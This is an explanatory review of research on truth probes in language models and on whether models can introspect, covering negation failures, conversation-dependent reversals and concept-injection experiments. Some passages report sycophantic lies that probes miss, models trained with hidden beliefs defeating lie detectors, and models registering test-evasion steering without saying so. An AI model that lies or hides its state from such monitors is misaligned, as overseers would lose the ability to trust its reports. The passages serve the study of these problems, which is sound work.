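Here h is the list of activations for one sentence, μ is the average of h over the training sentences, w is the list of coefficients, and the dot is the dot product. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the probe labels the sentence "true" if this number is above 0.5.

Researchers call w a truth direction, but like the direction labelled "evil", it is strictly just whatever separated the two groups of examples.

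### A probe that detects the wrong property

An imaginary model has only two activations for each sentence it reads. The first is +1 if people commonly assert the sentence and −1 if they don't. The second is +1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false. A researcher trains a probe on 500 well-known truths, which have activations (1, 1), and 500 falsehoods that nobody asserts, which have activations (−1, −1). The average activation, μ, is zero, so it drops out.

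Suppose the probe learns the coefficients w = (2, 0). It gives true training sentences a score of σ(2) = 0.88 and false ones σ(−2) = 0.12, so it classifies them all correctly. If the first activation has the wrong sign for 5% of new sentences of the same kind, the probe classifies 95% of them correctly. The coefficients (0, 2) would have fitted the training data equally well, so we can't tell from that data which property the probe detects.

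The researcher then tries 100 common misconceptions, such as "Lightning never strikes the same place twice", and 100 obscure truths, such as "Scandium has atomic number 21". The misconceptions have activations (1, −1) and score 0.88, while the obscure truths have (−1, 1) and score 0.12. With the same 5% error rate in the first activation, accuracy falls from 95% to 5%.

A mixed test could easily hide this failure. If truth and common assertion differed in only a tenth of the sentences, accuracy would be 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86%, which looks good.

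The same difficulty arises with real probes. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that nearly coincide with truth in such datasets, including being easy to verify online and being accepted by scientists. Researchers can remove some of these coincidences by choosing sentences more carefully. But they need sentences they can label with confidence, which excludes disputed claims about economics or free will. Those are often the claims where they would most like to know what a model believes.

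### The problem of negation

Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether probes still worked on negated sentences. They trained the probes on activations from LLaMA 30b and tested them on scientific facts. At the model's last layer, accuracy was 82.6% on ordinary sentences and 40.8% on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then added the ordinary scientific facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

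A probe that detected truth should have done much better. The original probes had scored well on a new topic, so a high score of that kind isn't enough to establish that a probe detects truth. The model may still have had a representation of truth that a different probe or layer might have revealed.

Burns and colleagues (2022) had proposed a way to find a truth direction without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs of sentences that can't both be true, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe gives them scores p₁ and p₂, training minimizes

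(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term penalizes scores that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes scores near 0.5, since otherwise the probe could satisfy the first term by giving every sentence 0.5. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 produce a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 produce a loss of 0.01.

Levinstein and Herrmann report that this method was often more than 80% accurate and tended to be slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This suggested a model could represent a sentence as true and still label it false. But accuracy was only 62.1% for GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same basic design as ChatGPT.

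When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, the loss was close to zero but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for ordinary sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. The probe had mostly learned to detect "not", which is enough to make the loss low. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to prevent this, but the adjustment didn't work for these sentences.

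A better adjustment might solve that problem. A more basic problem is that many things besides truth are logically consistent. The sentences that are true in a well-plotted novel, for example, are consistent with each other, so a probe that detected truth in the novel could get a low loss.

### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The imaginary probe shows why the standards need to be applied together.

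Accuracy means that what researchers decode should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. The probe meets this standard on well-known facts but fails on misconceptions. It may fail because it detects the wrong property, or because the model really believes that lightning never strikes twice, in which case the probe has correctly detected the model's belief. Researchers can't use accuracy to distinguish these explanations, because models, like people, can have false beliefs.

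Coherence means that the decoded beliefs fit together, including across negations, rephrasings and combinations of sentences. The probe does well on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", scoring them 0.88 and 0.12. It does badly on "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "The number of stars in the Milky Way is odd". People rarely assert either, so both get 0.12, although one must be true. The researcher can detect this failure without knowing how many stars there are. However, a probe for "true according to a standard encyclopedia" might pass most such tests.

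Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work across subjects. The imaginary probe could meet this standard, because people commonly assert truths about geography, chemistry and much else. Herrmann and Levinstein include the standard partly for practical reasons. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, it would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have no general way to read them.

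Use means that the model must rely on the representation as it would rely on a belief. Suppose someone asks the imaginary model whether a tree that lightning has just struck is a safe place to shelter. If changing the first activation leaves the advice the same and changing the second reverses it, the model is relying on the truth and the probe was reading the wrong activation. If only changing the first activation reverses the advice, the model is relying on the misconception that lightning never strikes the same place twice.

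This is the most informative of the four tests, but it is hard to do. Researchers can easily check whether a model uses a representation of plural nouns by changing it and seeing whether "is" replaces "are". But a belief can affect almost anything, and its effect depends on the model's goal. For example, a model can use a true belief about lightning to deceive somebody as well as to inform them.

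Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the need for this standard with a man whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The man can make excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's predictions. These forecasts come entirely from his uncle, but his uncle neither believes them nor uses them to buy shares. A probe can likewise extract accurate answers that the model never uses.

### Truth directions in different layers and tasks

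Later work suggests that the problem with negation is partly solvable. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues (2024) found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". They reported a classifier that separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between these directions depends on the layer. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were almost perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of sentence.

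One plausible explanation is that the early activations encode the match between Paris and France. This match makes "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false, so a probe that detects it gets negated sentences backwards. The general truth direction becomes dominant only later, and the two signals were about equally strong at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied. This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used the last layers of an older model.

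Results also depend on the task. Truth directions appeared in later layers for arithmetic, or for counting how many cities in a list are in Germany, than for simple facts. Probes also generalized much worse when checking a sentence required several steps. Telling the model to assess whether a sentence was correct changed the truth direction and could improve generalization on factual tasks. A probe may therefore fail because the model works out the answer only after the point being probed.

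*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind usually worked on others, but they failed on sycophantic lies, which a model tells to please a user. Training a probe on all the kinds together restored good performance. Models seem to have both general and specialized truth directions, so they partly meet the standard of uniformity. But a safety team can't assume that a probe trained on geographical facts will detect sycophantic lies.

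### Changes during a conversation

Even a good truth direction may change meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They added either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer and trained a probe on the activations to distinguish factual answers from nonfactual ones.

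Lampinen and colleagues then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The probe began to classify false answers as factual and true ones as non-factual. It had probably learned to detect the appropriate answer, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe that also worked on opposite day.

They tested the new probe on longer conversations, including one in which a model discussed whether it was conscious and another in which it talked about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. They subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one. For questions related to the conversation, this difference went from positive to negative, while for general science questions it stayed roughly the same. The reversal occurred even though they had only given Gemma the text of conversations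 written by other people or models. A science fiction story that was clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

The model might have changed its beliefs, but a script in which it claims to be a god is poor evidence that it has. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the conversation leads the model to play a role. The direction might then represent what is true from the character's point of view, and an actor need not share a character's beliefs. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could interrupt the conversation with a practical task that depends on the disputed fact and see which answer the model acts on.

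These changes also complicate tests of whether a model uses a direction. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true and altered its activations along a candidate truth direction. If the model's answers get systematically worse, that is evidence that it uses the direction. But Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A successful intervention on a single question therefore doesn't establish what effect the intervention would have later in a conversation.

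Lying is another difficult test, because a lie detector has to find a belief that differs from the model's output. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Cooney checked these beliefs in the models' written reasoning and confirmed that they carried over to new tasks. When models lied because a prompt gave them a reason to, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But on the 13 trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse.

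Only a judge that read the written reasoning still performed well, with an average accuracy of 82% across lies and honest answers, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. The other detectors' drop in accuracy also suggests that success on prompted lies may depend on features of the prompt or the role it sets up.

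### The case for representation

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more optimistic about representation in general. They survey philosophers who have variously required a mental representation to carry information, affect behaviour, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet each requirement to a considerable degree.

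Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small model, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could still use probes to determine from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they changed the activations to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that fitted the new position. This is strong evidence that the model uses a representation of the board, though later work suggests that it may choose moves with a large collection of narrow rules.

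Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this is enough for belief. They think a believer also needs stable dispositions to act, and that it is an open question whether models have them. Agents that write software provide some of the best evidence that they do. Such an agent breaks a task into parts, runs tests and revises its plan when a test fails. This behaviour is easy to explain if the agent has beliefs about the code and a goal. But a user sets its goals, and its behaviour may reflect a patchwork of training and instructions.

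Employees work towards goals that others give them, so it seems a weak objection that a model's goals come from its user. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability a more serious objection, because a small change in wording can make a model behave quite differently. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing users, and say things it doesn't believe. The second reply needs independent evidence of what the model believes, because otherwise a defender could explain away any inconsistency as a lie.

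### The case for starting with behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal methods are too fragile to identify beliefs on their own. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that the client is innocent without believing it. The lawyer reasons and acts as if the client is innocent and keeps the arguments consistent with that, but might still refuse to lend the client money.

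Friedman and Duede say that acceptance changes with the stakes, whereas belief stays the same across contexts and responds to evidence. An accepted claim could therefore meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, at least within one setting. To distinguish acceptance from belief, researchers have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately, and training a probe on a list of labelled sentences varies neither.

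Smolin and Wilder's experiments come close to this test, although they didn't design them for it. In some questions, they told a model how bad it would be to miss a case of kidney disease compared with ordering an unnecessary test. If missing a case is r times as bad, the best policy is to test whenever the probability of disease is above 1/(r + 1), which is 33% when r is 2 and 5% when r is 19. A single degree of belief per patient predicted the most capable models' answers well across these different stakes, and allowing two numbers per patient didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

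If a model had merely accepted that a patient was ill when the stakes were high, one number shouldn't have worked so well. The result favours belief over acceptance, though only for one-off decisions with imaginary consequences. Smolin and Wilder also found that asking the best models for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. So asking may be a good way to measure a capable model's beliefs when it has no reason to mislead.

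Friedman and Duede compare interpretability with the study of weakly electric fish, which use electric fields to find objects in the dark. Researchers had been applying signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realized that prey produce much more localized signals, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede think interpretability researchers should likewise find out what a model does in varied conversations before looking for the mechanism.

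The word "belief" may often be unnecessary. Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and observed related choices, such as whether a model picked disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models had debated or read about a subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Someone deciding whether to deploy such a model can use this finding without settling whether it has beliefs. But the word would be useful if attributing beliefs to the model helped predict choices that Geng and colleagues hadn't tested.

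Friedman and Duede are right that a probe result from one context can mislead. Lampinen and colleagues found reversals that show this clearly, but they found them by applying a probe at several points in a conversation. Behavioural tests in a single context have the same weakness. A model that flatters its users may give consistent answers to one user and different ones to the next. The best remedy is to vary the context in both kinds of test.

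The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a more ambitious programme, propositional interpretability, which aims to understand models through their propositional attitudes, such as believing that the bus leaves at eleven or wanting to catch it. Friedman and Duede don't reject this programme, but they argue that it needs behavioural evidence too. Truth probes could supply only part of this programme. A probe scores sentences that a researcher chooses, so it doesn't show which beliefs a model is relying on at a given moment, or what the model wants.

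### What a probe result supports

Suppose a company uses a language model to interview job applicants and wants to know whether the model believes an applicant is qualified. Researchers train a probe on the model's activations from past interviews, and it distinguishes qualified from unqualified applicants 90% of the time. This shows that information about qualifications can be decoded from the activations. But the information might just come from the applicant's list of degrees, and the model might ignore it when making a recommendation.

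The researchers then change the activations along the probe's direction, and the model recommends different applicants. If equally large changes in random directions don't affect its recommendations, the model probably uses something that the direction represents. But if qualified applicants in the training data also tended to sound confident, the model might be responding to confidence rather than qualifications. The researchers should therefore include qualified applicants who sound nervous and unqualified ones who sound confident.

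To claim that a model believes a job applicant is qualified, researchers would need to show that the same internal state also affects other judgments in sensible ways, such as the salary the model suggests and how well it expects the applicant to perform. A bad reference should weaken that state, but telling the model that the company urgently needs staff should not, even if the model then recommends weaker applicants. The state should also keep its meaning throughout the interview. Researchers have tested several of these properties separately, but a convincing case for belief would need to show all of them for one representation in one model.

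## How to test the claim that a model introspects

Introspection is knowledge of one's own internal states that doesn't come from observing one's behaviour. If models could introspect reliably, researchers could find out what a model believes by asking it. Experiments since 2025 show that some models can sometimes report that researchers have altered their activations. The models are much worse at reporting what the alteration was, and being able to report an alteration doesn't show that a model can explain its decisions.

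### Self-descriptions without introspection

Language models learn from people's descriptions of their thoughts, so they can write convincing descriptions of their own thoughts whether or not those descriptions are true. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. One of the six steps in the account was reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating the way people talk about writing. A reader of the online essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* comments that learning to predict what people say when they introspect is training in acting.

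Training can teach a model to describe itself correctly without introspecting. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey gives the example of a model that has learned to call itself a transformer-based language model without examining its own architecture. A model can also learn about itself by reading its own output. If researchers steer a model so strongly toward a concept that it keeps writing about it, the model may point this out after a few sentences, but anyone else who read those sentences could do the same.

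### Confident wrong accounts in people

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected cases in which people explained their own behaviour confidently and wrongly. In one, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left, but attributed their choice to the quality of the fabric. When the researchers asked whether position had mattered, the shoppers denied it.

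In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, words that participants had memorized changed some of their later answers. The researchers asked the participants which words had influenced them and asked outsiders to guess, a comparison that is also useful for AI. The two groups largely agreed, but neither was right about the actual influences. The participants therefore seem to have relied on the same common-sense theories as the outsiders.

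These findings concern the causes of behaviour, so they don't show that people are wrong about whether they have a headache or which song is going through their head. But the comparison with outsiders applies to any self-report. If a stranger with the same information could give the same answer, a correct answer isn't evidence of introspection.

### Three definitions and one self-report

Researchers disagree about what introspection requires beyond a true self-description. Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this definition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose somebody takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up. You can correctly say that you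 have a fever, and the fever helped cause your answer, but you haven't introspected.

Song and colleagues require privileged access, meaning that a model introspects only if its process for learning about its own states is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same or less computation. Lindsey requires that the model's report be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, and not depend on the model's own output. The model must also recognize the state internally before reporting it.

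A model might report that its "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, is low. The software divides the score of each possible next token by the temperature before applying softmax. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 88% at a temperature of 0.5, but only 62% at a temperature of 2. The model's input does not include the setting. When Comșa and Shanahan set Gemini 1.0 Pro to a low temperature and asked about it, Gemini estimated that the temperature was low because its recent responses had been consistent and focused.

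| Definition | Requirement that decides the case | Is the report introspective? |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | The temperature helps to cause an accurate report | Yes, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the report |
| Song and colleagues | The model does better than an outsider could at no greater cost | No, because an outsider could read the same text |
| Lindsey | The information doesn't come from the model's own output | No, because the model relied on its earlier responses |

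Song and colleagues then checked how accurate such reports are. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual, ordinary or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and none did better than guessing. These reports don't satisfy even the least demanding definition of introspection, because they aren't reliably accurate.

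A definition that compares a model with an outsider also has to specify what information the outsider can use. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* compares the model with a second model that has the same resources but has access only to the first one's inputs and outputs. Song and colleagues' wording might also let the outsider use a probe on the activations that takes little compute. If a model reported something that a simple probe could extract just as well, it would have privileged access by MIT's definition but perhaps not by Song and colleagues'.

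### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They also trained a second model on records of the first one's actual behaviour. *Looking Inward* reports that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models predicted themselves better than the second model did, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's subjects had no such advantage over outsiders. But the models struggled to predict features of long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't help with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

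A model might predict its own behavior by running the same computation that would produce it. People can similarly predict which film they would choose by imagining the choice. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this counts as privileged access, but point out that it doesn't require the model to represent any of its own states.

Later work has extended these results. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models predict their own behaviour better than comparable models can predict it, though a good result for one model or task doesn't necessarily carry over to another. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models to make decisions according to simple preferences but not to describe those preferences, and some of the models could still describe them faithfully. These models represented the preferences in the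 same place as the apparent mechanism for self-report. Comparing a model with an outside predictor can't provide this kind of evidence, but so far the internal method can only distinguish groups of models and can't certify an individual one.

### Concept injection

Lindsey's method, concept injection, gives researchers an internal state whose content they know because they put it there. The main experiment works as follows:

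1. Record the model's activations in one layer just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a vector for bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so in some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. In injection trials, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations in that layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. In control trials, add nothing.
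5. Have another model judge whether the answer is coherent, reports an injection, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept.

The last condition prevents the model from noticing the injection by reading its own answer. The yes-or-no question also matters, because a vector for bread can easily make a model write "bread", but there is no obvious reason why it would make the model write that it has detected something.

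Lindsey tested nine released Claude models. The best two, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, met all the conditions in about 20% of trials. None of the nine reported an injection in 100 control trials, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The 20% is a best case in that Lindsey chose the layer and strength that worked best. However, it understates detection, because a model that noticed an injection but named the wrong concept counted as failing.

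The effect depended strongly on the layer and strength of Lindsey's injections. In Opus 4.1, it peaked at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey injected at later layers, the model sometimes reported an injection only after it had written the word. The model usually didn't report weak injections. With strong ones, the injected concept dominated the answer, so that after an injection of "vegetables" the model wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Occasionally the model denied detecting anything and then wrote about the concept.

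Lindsey also checked whether the vectors simply made Opus 4.1 say yes more often. They didn't on unrelated questions whose right answer was no. But when Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, and only 2 of 50 answers seemed to refer to the injected concept.

### Injection before the question

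Lindsey's vector was still active while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) instead injected a concept into an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, only while it processed the opening of a conversation whose text they had fixed in advance. They then switched off the injection, asked the model about it, and measured the probability it gave to "yes". Traces of the injection remained available because a transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for later use.

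With the question alone, an injection barely changed the probability of "yes", from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how earlier activations can influence later computation and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability was then 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one, so the document did more than make the model more likely to say "yes" in general. Documents of similar length about gardening or human introspection helped much less.

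It isn't clear why the explanation helped. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Without any document, Qwen's accuracy was about 50% when the prompt described the injection correctly, but 68% when the prompt was a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". With a page of meaningless filler text, accuracy on the vague question rose to 84%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that the model could answer the vague question from the direct effect of the concept, without recognizing that anyone had intervened.

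Qwen also did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had changed its weights. It could apparently detect a change without detecting that the prompt described it incorrectly.

A model may register more than its answers show. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-choosing step to earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. This matters for safety tests in which researchers steer a model to stop it from recognizing that it is being tested, because the model may register the steering without mentioning it.

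### Hits, false alarms and readiness to say yes

If a model reports an injection equally often whether or not there is one, it isn't detecting anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives figures for three versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The base version has only learned to predict text, and the instruct version has further training as an assistant. The third is the instruct version with a direction linked to refusing requests removed from its activations.

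| Version | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 41.7% | 42.3% | 0.0 | 0.20 |
| Instruct | 10.8% | 0% | Not calculable | Not calculable |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.81 | 0.55 |

The last two columns use the formulas from the inattentional blindness experiments and the base model's highest hit rate at moderate injection strengths. The base model reports injections nearly four times as often as the instruct model, but its reports carry no information about whether an injection occurred. The instruct model rarely reports an injection, but its reports are correct.

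Removing the refusal direction may only make the model more willing to say yes, although it seems to make the model far better at detection. We can't calculate d′ for the instruct model because its observed false-alarm rate was exactly zero, which would make d′ infinite. If the true rate was 0.12%, or about one in 860 trials, then d′ was already 1.81 and only the criterion changed. Researchers would need thousands of control trials to measure a rate that low. Either way, the instruct model's 10.8% detection rate is a poor guide to what it can distinguish.

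The same researchers tested published versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, to find the training stage at which the ability appears. The model did not distinguish injection trials from control trials after its initial training on text, or after further training to imitate sample answers. The ability appeared with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour one answer over another in each pair. When the researchers repeated this stage themselves, the hit rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. When they instead trained the model to imitate only the preferred answers, the hit rate was 13.5 points below the false-alarm rate. The contrast between better and worse answers was therefore important, but no single subject area in the training data was necessary.

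They also traced the mechanism in Gemma. After an injection, a very large number of features called "evidence carriers" each respond weakly to particular kinds of change. Together they suppress a smaller set of "gate" features that normally promote the answer "no". When the researchers returned the strongest gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed activity into trials without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. These results are good causal evidence that the gates affect the report. The mechanism also explains how a model can detect many different concepts, since different evidence carriers act on the same gates.

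### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts and two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In the best layer for each model, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in control trials, though Qwen had only 30 of these and Llama only 50. The models named the correct concept much less often, with peak rates of 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

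Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those times it said "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the content, we would expect near misses instead, such as "butter" for "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change detection and naming separately. Putting the concept word into the conversation before the question raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by at most 11.4. When they stopped the injection just before the answer began, Qwen still detected it almost as often, but mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in a later layer. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones. This suggests that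 the models often name the right concept because the vector keeps making the word more likely, not because they recognized the concept when they detected the injection.

The Gemma experiments support the same conclusion. Returning the gates to normal greatly reduced detection. But when the researchers began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, the model still named the concept in 46.2% of trials, compared with 57.7% before.

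Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more sensitivity to content. After the injection ended, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could often pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, and with the best prompt it was almost always right about "programming". It never picked "cats" or "bread" correctly. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognizes them as effects on itself, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

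Lederman and Mahowald also found false alarms that ordinary control trials can't reveal. When they injected a concept at one strength in Qwen's best layer and asked whether it felt as though it had hands, it answered yes 29% of the time. When they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered yes 16.3% of the time. With injections in many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. In the layers the researchers went on to study, the odd questions got fewer yes answers than the real question did, so they still find some evidence of detection. But part of the 53.9% probably reflects a tendency to answer yes to strange suggestions when something has disturbed the model's activations.

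### Rival explanations

A general shift towards "yes" may fully explain why small models report injected thoughts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked small models either about injected thoughts or about other things, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. The injection raised the models' preference for "yes" equally in both cases.

Asking a model where a concept was injected, not just whether one was, rules out a readiness to say yes as the explanation for its correct answers. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters ten labelled positions in a text and asked which one, if any, the researchers had altered. On average, the models named the right position in 44% to 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.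 They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of control trials. The researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for concepts in general.

A model may still need to do very little to answer correctly about location. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences and trained a simple probe to identify which one from the activations at the point where the model would answer. They used versions of OLMo 3 32B from different stages of training. The table shows how often the probe and the model were right.

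| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even before any training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. An injection evidently leaves an obvious trace, and a model might learn to report that trace without being able to inspect anything else about its computation. Rubin and colleagues add that the model may not use the same trace as the probe. The size of the injection may also matter, since the added vector was four times as long as a typical activation vector.

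The finished base model's score of 89.6% is hard to reconcile with the idea that introspection begins only with preference training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that a closely related base model couldn't tell whether an injection had occurred. However, Rubin and colleagues told their model that they might have altered a sentence and asked it to choose one, so it never had to decide whether there had been an injection. Base models may already be sensitive to changes, and preference training may add the ability to say no when there was no injection.

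Singh and colleagues suggest instead that models detect something unusual without detecting that anyone has changed their activations. Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so both explanations predict the same answers. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the text that it was obsessed with a concept and left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often classified these trials as injections. The models still couldn't distinguish the two kinds of manipulation when the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a possible answer.

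Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection, provided that the anomaly is internal and causes the report in the right way. This seems a reasonable answer to part of the objection. A woman who keeps thinking about bread may be right that she has the thought but wrong about whether an advertisement caused it. Singh and colleagues agree that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. Their experiment is evidence against the claim that these models recognize interventions as interventions, but it leaves open whether the models monitor their states.

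Their more basic objection is that detection doesn't require a model to represent its own states at all. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeded a certain length. Its reports would be accurate, would depend on the state, and wouldn't rely on earlier output. But it would have no representation of having a thought about bread, so it would fail Lindsey's criterion of internal recognition. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence on this criterion.

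Gemma's detection mechanism does more than check a vector's length. For 23.3% of the tested pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both the difference between the two concepts' vectors and the opposite of that difference, so detection can't depend on a single direction that promotes "yes". But this complexity doesn't show that the model recognizes its own state. To show that, researchers would have to find an internal representation of the fact that the model is in a certain state, then change that representation without changing the state and see whether the model's report changes too.

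### The abilities that have support

The evidence best supports a limited counterpart to noticing that something is on one's mind. Some models can detect states that researchers have injected at rates above chance, though they often fail. It is less certain whether they can detect states that arise naturally. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports a moderate overlap between the attention heads models use to report artificial changes and those they use to report naturally occurring signals. The same experiments also give reason for caution, because a model can report a signal accurately by relying on something else correlated with it. Training on direct interventions reduced this problem.

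The self-prediction experiments provide some support for the claim that models know their own dispositions. The claim that models know the content of their states has weaker support, because so many of the correct names for injected concepts seem to depend on the injection still pushing the model toward them.

Models also show something like the human ability to tell an intended remark from a slip of the tongue. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 typically answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey altered the activations from before the word so that they represented bread, the model answered that it had meant to say it. Its answer depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on whether the word fitted the text. But Lindsey had supplied the word in both cases,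 so the model was claiming an intention it had never acted on. The shoppers who credited their choice of stockings to the fabric made a similar mistake.

The injection experiments don't test whether a model knows its reasons for a decision. When Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, it gave the kind of plausible but wrong explanation that Nisbett and Wilson collected. The experiments don't test for feelings either. Claude sometimes described an injected thought as intrusive or overly intense, but Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments.

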